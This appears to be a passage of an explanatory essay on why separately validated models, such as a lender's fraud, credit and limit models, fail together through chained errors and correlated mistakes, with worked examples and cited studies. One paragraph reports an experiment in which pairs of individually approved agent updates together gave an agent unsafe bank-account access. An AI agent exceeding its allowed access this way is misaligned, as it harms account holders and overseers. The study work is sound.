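# Why separately validated models can fail together once deployed side by side

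## What a passed validation establishes, and what it leaves out

Banks, insurers, hospitals and online platforms leave many routine decisions to models. A model is a method that turns input data into an estimate, score, decision or text that a person or system acts on. Large organisations run many models at once. Among the 44 banks in Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), one of the largest US banks has between 2,500 and 4,999 models, while some model-risk teams look after only 25 to 74.

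Before a model goes into use, people who did not build it normally validate it, meaning they check that it performs as expected for its intended use. In component-wise validation, an organisation tests and approves each model separately. This is appealing because each model has an owner, a purpose and a record of right and wrong answers to test against. But it can miss failures in which models that passed all their tests produce a harmful result once they run side by side.

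Suppose a credit-card lender uses five models. A fraud model estimates how likely it is that an application or payment is fraudulent, and a credit-scoring model estimates how likely an applicant is to default. A credit-limit model uses each cardholder's spending and repayment history to set how much they may borrow. A collections model ranks overdue accounts by how likely they are to be repaid, so that staff know whom to call. A marketing model identifies the people most likely to respond to an offer of a new card. A different team built each model, and each model has its own validation report showing that it passed.

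The lender is invented but ordinary. Scores of all five kinds appear in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. It is a chapter of the FDIC's manual for examiners of credit-card lenders and contains text from 2007. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the most common uses of AI in risk and compliance are fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%).

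### What the validator does

The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which carries the text of the US bank guidance SR 11-7, gives an official description of validation work. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, gives a shorter one.

For the credit-scoring model, the validator first reviews the design, checking which variables the developers chose and why, and whether the people in the data resemble those the lender will score. According to the FDIC manual, development data normally include at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly (such as those 90 days overdue or written off) and about 750 rejected applicants. The developers have to infer how the rejected applicants would have performed because those applicants never had a card.

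The next check uses holdout data, which are cases the developers did not use to fit the model. A model can fit the quirks of its development data so closely that it looks better there than it is, so holdout data measure how well it does on new cases. The credit-scoring model passes if good and bad accounts get clearly different scores and accounts with worse scores default more often.

But holdout cases often come from the same months as the rest of the data, so they reveal little about later months. To test the model on later months, the validator needs a back-test, which compares the model's forecasts with what happened in a period not used in development. Suppose the model forecast a 4% default rate for a band of 10,000 accounts, or 400 defaults. If the forecast is right and accounts default independently, the count will fall between about 362 and 438 some 95% of the time. A count of 410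 is therefore no cause for concern, but at 470 the validator would look for a missing factor or a faulty assumption. Back-tests can be slow. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by the likelihood of serious delinquency over the following 24 months, so a full back-test takes two years.

In a sensitivity test, the validator changes the inputs slightly and checks how much the output changes. If a small change in stated income produces a large jump in estimated risk, the model is unstable. Changing several inputs together can expose unplanned interactions between them, and testing extreme values shows where the model stops being reliable. But the test covers only one model's inputs and doesn't include the lender's other four models.

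Monitoring continues after launch. Staff check that the input data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval, track how often loan officers override the score, and compare the model's estimates with another model's. A common statistic is the population stability index, which compares today's applicants with the development sample. If eᵢ is the share of the development sample in score band i and aᵢ is the share of today's applicants in that band, the index is the sum over all bands of (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

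A passed validation means that the model's error is within its limits on data like the test data, provided everything around the model stays as it was during testing. A lender needs to know this, because a credit-scoring model that cannot tell good accounts from bad is inadequate however well its interactions with other models are understood. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that testers judge a component by its behaviour under assumed conditions, so the verdict depends on how well they anticipated the conditions of use. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a standard measure of how well a model separates one class of cases from another.) They argue that high scores on such measures are necessary but are properties of a component, and do not establish that the system around it is safe.

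A passed validation does not cover how the model's errors correlate with those of other models, what happens to its output downstream, or how the environment changes once all the models act.

### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose 10,000 applications arrive from fraudsters who use invented identities and do not intend to repay. Both the fraud model and the credit-scoring model should flag them. Each missed 5% of such cases in validation, so each will miss about 500 of these. The lender rejects an application if either model flags it, so it loses money only on the applications that both miss.

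The two validation reports do not contain that number. It could be zero, because two lots of 500 misses fit easily into 10,000 applications without touching. It could be 500, if the models miss the very same applications. In general, for error rates p₁ and p₂, the joint failure rate (the share of cases on which both models are wrong) obeys

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The upper limit holds because the overlap of two sets cannot be larger than the smaller set, and the lower limit because two sets that add up to more than the whole must overlap by at least the excess. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For two models at 5%, they give a range from 0% to 5%, and every row below is consistent with the same pair of validation reports.

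| How the misses line up | Applications both models miss | Fraud-model misses that the credit-scoring model catches |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same application | 0 | 500 of 500 |
| Independently | 25 | 475 of 500 |
| Always on the same application | 500 | 0 of 500 |

More testing of each model separately does not show how often both miss the same case. A million extra holdout cases would only make the estimate of each model's 5% miss rate more precise. Improving one model does lower the maximum possible overlap. If the fraud model missed only 1% of cases, the two could not both miss more than 1%. But the actual overlap could still be anywhere from zero to that maximum. Measuring it requires running both models on the same cases and counting the shared misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a paper on comparing image-recognition systems with human viewers, treats this as a prerequisite for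 any comparison of errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both models are wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on as many as 5% if they overlap as much as possible, though each model's accuracy is the same either way. The paper is about using one language model to check another, where people tend to take agreement as a sign that the answer is right. The lender is in the same position, because its second model adds protection only on the cases that the first gets wrong and the second gets right.

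Errors that coincide sometimes do less harm than errors that don't. Suppose each model also wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. The lender refuses anyone whom either model flags, so it turns away 5% of honest applicants if the false alarms fully overlap and 10% if they never do. Whether overlap hurts depends on how the lender combines the outputs, which is not a property of either model.

### What happens to the output, and to the environment

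A validator who compares fraud scores with confirmed fraud doesn't learn how the credit-limit model uses those scores. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that improving one model can worsen the models that use its output, even after developers retrain those models. They produced the effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. The lender's fraud team could therefore release a version that has a lower error rate and passes validation, but makes the credit-limit model worse. To rule this out, a tester has to run the credit-limit model as well, which means testing the two models together.

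The models also change the conditions in which each was tested. If the marketing model starts selecting more people who answer offers because they are short of money, the credit-scoring model will receive applications from people unlike those in its development sample. The population stability index will probably rise. The monitoring team can tell from this that the applicants have changed, but not that another of the lender's models caused the change. Meanwhile, the marketing model looks excellent by its own measure, since more people are answering offers.

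### System-level failures

The FDIC guidance gives two main causes of model risk. A model may be flawed because of a coding error or a poor choice of data. Or a sound model may be misused, as when a bank applies a score developed on borrowers with strong credit histories to borrowers with weak ones. A validator who examines that one model and its use has a fair chance of finding either problem.

A system-level failure is a harmful outcome of several models running together, and it can happen even when every model stays within its own limits. Suppose the fraud model holds back a customer's monthly payment because the money came from an unfamiliar bank account, so the payment reaches the card account late. The credit-limit model takes late payment as an input and cuts the customer's limit, and the collections model queues the customer for a call about a debt, even though the customer paid on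 time. The fraud model raised a false alarm, but its validation allowed for some false alarms. The other two models worked as intended on the record they received.

The idea comes from the study of engineering accidents. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examined five spacecraft losses and mishaps of the 1990s and found that in most cases the components "operated according to their specifications" while their combined behaviour was disastrous. The most likely explanation for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander fits this pattern. The sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they would, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software took the signal for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres up, and the craft hit the ground at 22 metres per second. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the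 main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected input value and both shut down, as their designers had intended a faulty computer to do. The backup was there to protect against random hardware faults, and it could not help when the same input shut down both computers.

In these failures, the missing requirement concerned another part or new surroundings, so testing the component against its own specification would not have exposed the omission. The failures could still be called ordinary faults, since the lander's requirements were incomplete and Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which looks much like misuse. In hindsight, investigators can nearly always name a requirement that some specification should have contained.

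After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow described "system accidents", in which separate failures interact in ways that operators cannot follow. He thought them inevitable wherever interactions are complex and a change in one part quickly affects the rest. But Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that parts can interact unsafely even when none has failed, and that designers can often loosen the connections between them. In their example, air traffic control, designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. The lender could do something similar by having a clerk review held payments before the credit-limit model runs.

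Controlled experiments on AI agents, which are language-model systems that use tools to pursue a goal, show that separately approved parts can fail together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied updates to an agent's memory, instructions and tools in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. In one of their examples, one update adds a person to an authorised group and another gives the group's members access to a bank account. Each is harmless until the other is in place. For every pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither, with each alone and with both. They kept only pairs in which the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with either update alone. In a simulated banking environment, 22 of 157 such pairs (14%) were unsafe together. On a much broader benchmark, 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) were.

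The experiment combined parts of a single agent, not five models in five departments, and the gap between the two rates shows how much the result depends on which parts are combined. Neither figure is an estimate for banks. The experiment does show that parts that pass individually can fail together, even with no attacker involved. Testing every pair is not enough either. Zhang and colleagues also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe although every update and every pair in them was safe. The lender's five models make 26 combinations of two or more, and a bank with 2,500 models has about 3.1 million pairs. Most of those pairs never interact, so effort is best spent finding the ones that do.

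Models deployed together can be connected in several ways. One model's output becomes another's input. Accurate models make errors on the same cases, or depend on the same data, vendor or computing service. Several models act on one customer, or change the data from which others learn. Pricing and trading models react to each other's prices and trades. AI agents work in the same environment and may run on the same underlying language model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, argue in a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, that adding more agents cannot reduce the risk of a fault in such a shared model.

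## When one model's output is another model's input

The simplest connection between two models is a chain, in which an upstream model's output becomes an input to a downstream one. Suppose the lender's credit-limit model takes each cardholder's default probability from the credit-scoring model. An error in that probability then changes the limit, and the limit determines which purchases the lender approves.

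### How an error moves down the chain

For example, a cardholder might have a true default probability of 4%, which the credit-scoring model estimates at 5%. Near these values, the credit-limit model lowers the limit by $400 for each extra percentage point, so the scoring error lowers this customer's limit by $400. Even with the correct 4%, the credit-limit model would have set the limit $150 too high, so the limit ends up $250 too low.

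In general, let e be the upstream model's error, s the downstream model's sensitivity (how much its output changes per unit of change in that input) and d the error that the downstream model would make with a correct input. Then

error in the downstream output ≈ s × e + d.

For this cardholder, that is −400 × 1 + 150 = −250. In a longer chain, the sensitivities multiply. If each of three models doubles the error it receives, an error of 1 becomes 8, and if each halves it, the error shrinks to an eighth. AI agents pass errors to each other in a similar way, and *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) used single agents' responses to predict fairly well which errors would spread furthest.

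The formula is a first-order approximation, so it treats the downstream model as a straight line near the correct input. It fails at a cut-off. If the lender refuses a higher limit to anyone above 5%, estimates of 4.9% and 5.1% lead to opposite decisions, although a validator of the credit-scoring model would consider a 0.2-point difference negligible. Errors can also be harmless. A limit that is $250 too low makes no difference to a customer who never comes near it.

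Across many customers, the size of the combined error depends on whether the two models' errors tend to reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose the upstream errors have a standard deviation of one point, which changes the credit limit by $400, and the downstream model's own errors have a standard deviation of $300. The combined error then has a standard deviation of $500 if the two are independent (the square root of 400² + 300²), $700 if they always reinforce each other and $100 if they always cancel. The validation report on the credit-scoring model gives the one-point figure, and a report on the credit-limit model that used correct inputs gives the $400 and $300 figures, but neither report shows how the errors combine. A back-test of the credit-limit model on real past scores would capture the combined error, because those scores contained the upstream errors. That result is valid only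 until the credit-scoring team changes its model.

### Two correct averages with a wrong product

A chain of models can also be wrong from the first day, with no change to any model. Lenders commonly estimate expected loss by multiplying the probability of default by the loss given default, the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover after a default. Suppose a separate model estimates each number, and four years in five are good.

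| | Good years (probability 0.8) | Bad years (probability 0.2) | Average over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Loss given default | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| Expected loss | 0.30% | 3.60% | 0.96% |

Both models are right on average, at 2% and 36%. Multiplying those averages gives an expected loss of 0.72%, when the true figure is 0.96%. On $1 billion of card balances, the lender would expect to lose $7.2 million a year and would in fact lose $9.6 million. The gap is the covariance of the two quantities, which measures how far they move together:

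E[PD × LGD] = E[PD] × E[LGD] + Cov(PD, LGD).

Here PD is the probability of default, LGD is the loss given default, and E means the average. Multiplying the two averages assumes that the covariance of PD and LGD is zero, but it is 0.24 percentage points.

With 1,000 accounts a year for ten years, the eight good years produce 80 defaults in total and the two bad years produce 120. Most defaults therefore happen when recoveries are poor, and the average loss per default is 48%, although the average over years is 36%. A validator who compared the model's 36% with yearly averages would pass it, but one who pooled all the defaulted accounts would fail it.

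The Basel capital rules, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold, deal with this by specifying which average to use. The text published by the Bank for International Settlements requires a bank that estimates its own loss given default to set it no lower than the long-run default-weighted average, which counts each default equally. In the example, that average is 48%, and 2% × 48% gives the correct 0.96%. For retail loans, the rules also let a bank derive loss given default from its long-run loss rate. Dividing 0.96% by 2% gives the same 48%.

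The 48% is right for expected loss over many years, but capital is there to cover bad years. As the Basel Committee's *Background note on LGD quantification* (2004) explains, the capital formula converts a bank's ordinary default probability into the one to expect in extremely bad conditions:

stressed PD = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ, which the Committee sets, measures how strongly borrowers' finances follow the economy. With ρ at 4%, for instance, a default probability of 2% becomes about 7.1%. The formula then multiplies this by the loss given default, which it doesn't adjust for a downturn, so the bank has to supply a figure that already reflects one. In the example, the formula gives a loss of 3.4% of balances with the average loss given default of 48%, and 4.3% with the bad-year figure of 60%.

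Ideally the bank would estimate loss given default under the same extreme conditions as the stressed default probability. The Committee judged in 2004 that banks could not yet estimate or validate such a number, so it accepted one based on periods of high credit losses. A short history can also leave out bad years. The rules require at least five years of retail data, with a representative mix of good and bad years. If the years in the example are independent, about a third of five-year periods contain no bad year (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and a bank with such a history would calculate a default-weighted average of only 30%.

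The Basel rules correct for the interaction by changing what one of the two models has to estimate. They can do so because the formula at the end of the chain, including which two numbers it multiplies, is well known, as is the case for few other chains of models.

### Why a more accurate upstream model can make the system worse

It seems safe to assume that a better input gives a better output. Wu and colleagues show where this goes wrong by splitting the downstream model's excess error, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible model, into three terms:

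excess error = upstream error + downstream approximation error + downstream estimation error.

The upstream error is the error that would remain even if the downstream team built the best possible model on the output it receives. It is high when that output lacks something the downstream task needs. The approximation error is the extra error from restricting the downstream model to a certain type, such as one that can only separate two classes with a straight line. The estimation error comes from fitting that model to limited data.

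An upstream team can reduce its model's measured error even as any of these terms rises. The team's test may measure accuracy on cases that the downstream model never uses. Or the new output may be closer to the truth but harder for the downstream model to learn from, because a straight line no longer separates the classes or because the downstream team no longer has enough data.

When two upstream models feed one downstream model, its performance also depends on how well their outputs complement each other. Suppose the fraud team improves its model until its scores match those of the credit-scoring model. The credit-limit model then loses the separate information that the old fraud scores provided, and it can get worse even though neither input has become less accurate.

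The researchers tested this on the detection system for cars and pedestrians, which starts with pictures from two side-by-side cameras. A model estimates each point's disparity, meaning how far it shifts between the two pictures. Near objects shift more than distant ones. A fixed calculation turns the disparities into a 3D map, and separate detectors find cars and pedestrians in it. The researchers trained one disparity model to minimise depth errors and a second to minimise disparity errors. The second had a lower average error on the disparity test, 1.21 against 1.28. The researchers then trained two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each disparity model's output. The scores below are average precision in 3D, where higher is better.

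| Detector | First disparity model | More accurate disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detectors got worse, and the fourth did too when the researchers scored positions as seen from above (50.49 to 48.29). The losses for cars are only about one point. The last column shows that every detector would have done much better with perfect disparities, so the problem was where the new model's errors fell. Its error shrank from 1.32 to about 1.2 for points within 20 metres and grew from 1.12 to about 1.2 for points beyond 40 metres. Most cars in the data are fairly far away, so the upstream error probably rose where the car detectors most needed accurate input.

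That explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. But the pedestrian detectors had also trained on distant people, whose outlines had become noisier, and this seems to have made them worse at detecting near ones. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the more accurate disparity model helped both designs, raising one's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and the other's from 44.10 to 46.14.

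A similar mismatch affects systems in which a search component, called a retriever, finds passages for a language model to use in its answer. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that irrelevant passages mislead the language model more when they come from a stronger retriever. A stronger retriever may still improve the answers overall, since it also finds more relevant passages. But a test that only counts relevant passages doesn't show that the irrelevant ones have become more misleading.

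### Repairing one part at a time

Some downstream models work well because they compensate for an upstream fault. Suppose the fraud model reports 2% whenever the true probability of fraud is 4%, and the credit-limit model has learned from past cases to double each score, so the two faults cancel. If the fraud team then corrects its model, the score rises to 4% and the credit-limit model treats it as 8%. The correction removes the fraud model's two-percentage-point error but introduces a four-percentage-point error in the probability used to set the customer's limit.

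In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), then engineers at Google, list entanglement of this kind among the maintenance problems of machine-learning systems and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper draws on their experience and doesn't measure how often each problem occurs. They also describe correction cascades, in which a team adapts an existing model to a slightly different task by training a second model to correct its output, and perhaps a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any one model makes the whole system worse, so the team can no longer improve the system one part at a time.

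In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues measured how correcting one component affects the output of a system that captions images in three steps. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns the words into candidate captions without seeing the image, and a reranker picks the caption that fits best. For 1,000 images, the researchers paid people to correct one component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version and asked people to rate the captions.

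Before any corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector raised this to 68.0%, correcting the language model to 59.3% and correcting the reranker to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, so they account for most of the 29.1-point gain from correcting all three together. The system's designers had still misjudged which component to correct first, because they expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

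When people corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. A difference of seven images in 1,000 could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the list was corrected, the language model assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead.

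Recent experiments also found compensating errors, though they were fairly uncommon. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) examined 114 repairs proposed by language models, each combining a choice of what to change with a choice of how much to change it. In 76 of them, correcting one choice made correcting the other more valuable. In six, correcting either choice alone made the result worse, but correcting both made it better. A team that tested one correction at a time would have rejected both corrections in those six cases.

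An average can also hide the damage a repair does. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, studied systems in which an AI agent repeatedly revises the software that stores and retrieves information from past conversations. In two of the methods, 17 of the 28 revisions aimed at the stage with the most failures raised the overall score, compared with 1 of the 42 aimed elsewhere. But the well-aimed revisions broke just as many previously correct answers, largely because they changed components that all questions share. In all but two of the settings, late revisions broke at least as many answers as they repaired. Some of this was noise, since 3% to 11% of outcomes changed when the researchers retested an unchanged system. Fang and colleagues therefore retested before accepting a revision and required its lasting repairs to outnumber the answers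 it broke. Together with better feedback and a chance to narrow harmful revisions, this raised accuracy on new questions by about three to five points.

### How often does improving a part improve the whole?

Evidence that these problems are exceptions comes from research on compound AI systems, which *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines as systems that handle tasks with several interacting components. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that a system's performance often rises when one component improves and the others stay the same. They used this to choose a language model for each component separately, and reported accuracy gains of 5% to 70% over using the same model throughout. In one task, the system had to find an entry in a table and solve the problem written there. Claude 3.5 always found the right entry but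 made mistakes in solving, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the reverse. The system made no mistakes when Claude found the entry and Gemini solved the problem.

The mathematical guarantee for Chen and colleagues' method requires that the best model for one component stay the best whichever models are used for the others, and that improving one component never hurt another. They say these conditions do not always hold. The lender's credit-limit model violates the first condition if it has learned to double the fraud score, because it then works better with the less accurate fraud model.

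Testing a component also requires a measure of quality that matches what the rest of the system needs. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) took pairs of outputs from single components in five systems and ran the later stages to see which output led to the better final result. When they gave GPT-4o 20 examples and asked it to judge the component outputs, it picked the better one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A scoring model trained on the systems' final results picked the better one 78.0% of the time.

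This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that a language model could judge components accurately. But their judge also saw the correct answer to the task and every component's output. The two results suggest that a component test is a good guide when it is built from the system's results, but may be a poor one when it measures what looks like good work in isolation. Most of a lender's validation tests are of the second kind, although testing a credit score against actual defaults is closer to the first.

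### Does retraining the downstream model solve the problem?

Retraining the downstream model after each upstream change often prevents this kind of failure. If the fraud team corrects a score that used to be half the true value, the credit-limit team can retrain on corrected scores, and its model will stop doubling them. More generally, retraining helps when the new output keeps everything in the old output that matters downstream, the downstream model is flexible enough to use it, and there are enough data to learn from.

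Wu and colleagues measured the losses in the table after retraining their detectors, so routine retraining was not enough there. The pedestrian detectors recovered only after they worked out the cause and changed the training data. Even then, Point-RCNN scored 34.20, about the same as its 34.42 before the disparity model was improved.

Retraining a downstream model cannot restore information that the upstream model has dropped. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured such losses in chains of language-model calls that solved mathematics problems. A four-stage chain using Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, solved 15.0% of the problems when each stage after the first received only the previous stage's message, and 55.5% when every stage also received the original problem. Adding text of similar length without the problem's words did not help in the three models tested,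 so the loss came from the missing information. A newer model, Gemma 4 12B, still lost 37.0 percentage points when later stages did not receive the original problem.

Much of the loss came from a stage that had to list the quantities in a problem, because the list could be correct and still leave out how the quantities related to each other. Asking that stage to keep the relationships as well cut the loss for Gemma 3 12B in a three-stage chain from 36.5 points to 7.0. When only one stage could see the original problem again, all seven models tested did better if that stage came after the lossy handover rather than before it. On one of the two sets of problems, all seven did worse when the earlier stage saw the problem again than when no stage did. The models had at most 24 billion parameters and the handover was deliberately narrow, so the size of the loss may not carry over to larger systems.

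Even where retraining would work, the downstream team has to do it at the right time. Suppose the fraud team releases a new version every month and the credit-limit team retrains once a year. For eleven months, the credit-limit model runs on scores from fraud-model versions that were not used in its training. Releasing both models together would avoid this, but the credit-limit team cannot start training until the fraud model is final, and teams whose models use the credit limits have to wait for the credit-limit model. To retrain, the credit-limit team also needs the new fraud model's scores for past customers. The lender can produce these if it kept the original inputs. Otherwise, the team has to wait for new cases and their outcomes, which can take two years for defaults.

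The downstream team may not know that the upstream model has changed, and the upstream team may not know that anyone else uses its model's output. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. If the fraud model writes its scores to a shared database, the marketing team can start using them to decide whom to leave out of a campaign. This violates neither model's validation standards, but the next change to the fraud score will alter the campaign, and no one will have planned to retrain or retest the marketing model. Access controls prevent this by making teams register before they use a score.

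In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined machine-learning systems at Microsoft with millions of users. They found that security weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, and that making the models more accurate did not remove these weaknesses. In one case, a model failed to stop invalid inputs, and the models after it processed data outside the range they were meant for.

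Retraining is harder still when the upstream model belongs to a supplier. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows mathematically that developers who adapt a supplier's model can undo some of its properties, but they remain constrained by the supplier's design choices and have to give up some performance to meet their own goals. A company that reaches a language model through a supplier's service often cannot retrain it and can only rewrite the prompts, or instructions, it gives the model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search tool whose prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview.

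Those are high pass rates, but the failures were on tasks that used to work, and the code that handled the answers was written for the old behaviour. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with one set of instructions was an upgrade overall, but the new model got 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports in its title that no single warning sign works everywhere, so a user can't rely on one to choose which answers to check. The user has to run the old and new versions on the same cases, and replay those cases through the rest of the chain before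 switching.

A more ambitious remedy is to train all the models in a chain together on the final result. Developers train a single neural network this way, working backwards from the final error to see how each part contributed. The method needs every step to respond smoothly to small changes, and many chains include decision trees, database searches or text messages that don't. An upstream model may also have hundreds of downstream users who want different things from it. Joint training can also undermine the separate tests. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) warns that a component can stop doing its assigned job while the final answers stay correct. If the lender trained its fraud and credit-limit models together only to reduce losses, the fraud score could become a general measure of unprofitable customers, which would mislead staff who used it to investigate fraud.

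Many teams could instead keep a frozen copy of the upstream model and switch to the new version only after testing it with their own model. Sculley and colleagues recommend this, but note that it means maintaining several versions and that the frozen one may become outdated. An outdated fraud model is a serious problem because fraudsters change their methods. If the credit-limit team kept using scores from last year's model for stability while the fraud team used this year's to block payments, the lender would be acting on two different estimates of the same customer's risk.

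## Why accurate models are wrong on the same cases

Two models can fail together even if neither uses the other's output. The lender's fraud and credit-scoring models each miss 5% of the 10,000 fraudulent applications. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 25 of the same applications. The true number is probably higher, because some applications are harder to catch than others. Few models will catch an applicant who has spent two years building a clean record under a false name, while almost any model will catch one whose address already appears on a dozen frauds.

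### Uneven difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for critical software such as flight control. Engineers hoped to make such software safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote on each output. People who predicted its benefits usually assumed the programs would fail independently.

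Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programs that people might write to one specification. The same reasoning works for models, so let d(x) be the share of possible models that get case x wrong. If a company draws two models at random, the chance that both are wrong on case x is d(x)², because the two developers worked separately. Averaging over all cases gives

P(both wrong) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d).

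The second step uses the definition of variance. E[d] is the average error rate of a model, so (E[d])² is the joint failure rate expected under independence, and Var(d) is the excess over that rate. Variance is never negative, so on average, models drawn this way fail together at least as often as independent ones. The two rates are equal only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of the fraudulent applications are easy and 10% are hard. The chance that a model misses an application, d, is 1% for the easy ones and 41% for the hard ones. Each model then misses 5% overall (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%).

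| | With easy and hard cases | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One given model wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Two given models both wrong | 1.69% | 0.25% |
| Three given models all wrong | 0.69% | 0.0125% |
| At least two of three wrong | 3.69% | 0.73% |

Both of the lender's models would miss about 169 applications, compared with 25 if their errors were independent overall. When one model misses an application, there is an 82% chance that the application is a hard one, so the chance that the second model also misses it rises from 5% to 34%. This happens even though neither model copied the other and their errors on any single application are still independent. As the last row shows, a majority vote of three models cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.7%, whereas it would fall to 0.7% if their errors were independent overall.

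Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried several invented distributions. In one, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers wanted a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. They would need five programs if failures were independent, but 17 with the uneven difficulty. On an input that 60% of possible programs get wrong, adding more programs even makes a wrong majority more likely.

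The formula is an average over randomly drawn pairs. Two particular models might fail on entirely different cases, as Eckhardt and Lee pointed out.

### Models built by different methods

The lender's two models don't come from one population, since a fraud model and a credit-scoring model use different data for different purposes. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to cover different development methods, as the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) recounts. If d_A(x) is the chance that a model built by method A fails on case x, and d_B(x) is the same for method B, then

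P(both wrong) = E[d_A × d_B] = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two models then fail together less often than independent models would. For example, a fraudster who has patiently built a good repayment record may pass a credit-scoring model that uses repayment history, but be caught by a fraud model that detects 30 applications from the same phone.

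Suppose 10% of cases are hard for each method, and each fails on 1% of its easy cases and 41% of its hard ones, as before. The joint failure rate then depends on how many hard cases the methods share.

| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Both models wrong |
|---|---|
| All | 1.69% |
| Half | 0.89% |
| One in ten | 0.25% |
| None | 0.09% |

Models built by two different methods fail together less often than independent models would only if the methods share fewer than one in ten of their hard cases. A partial difference still helps. Because (d_A − d_B)² is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It may still fail together more often than two models built by the better method.

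### Which systems does correlation harm?

Suppose an organisation runs ten models, each wrong on 5% of cases.

| How the errors fall | At least one model wrong | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% of cases | About 1 case in 10 trillion |
| With the easy and hard cases above | 19% of cases | About 1 case in 75,000 |
| Always on the same cases | 5% of cases | 5% of cases |

The average number of errors per case is 0.5 in every row, so correlation changes only how the errors are spread across cases. When a single error is enough to make a system fail, independent errors cause more failures than correlated ones. Suppose a payment has to pass ten fraud checks, each of which wrongly stops 5% of honest payments. If the checks err independently, together they stop 40% of honest payments, but if they all err on the same payments, they stop only 5%. The same applies to a calculation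 that needs all ten of its inputs to be right.

When models make identical errors, a system can't rely on one to catch what another misses. If each fraud check misses 5% of frauds, ten identical checks together also miss 5%, while ten independent ones would miss almost none. Similarly, a person wrongly rejected by one lender gains little by applying to others that make the same mistake.

### Programs written separately

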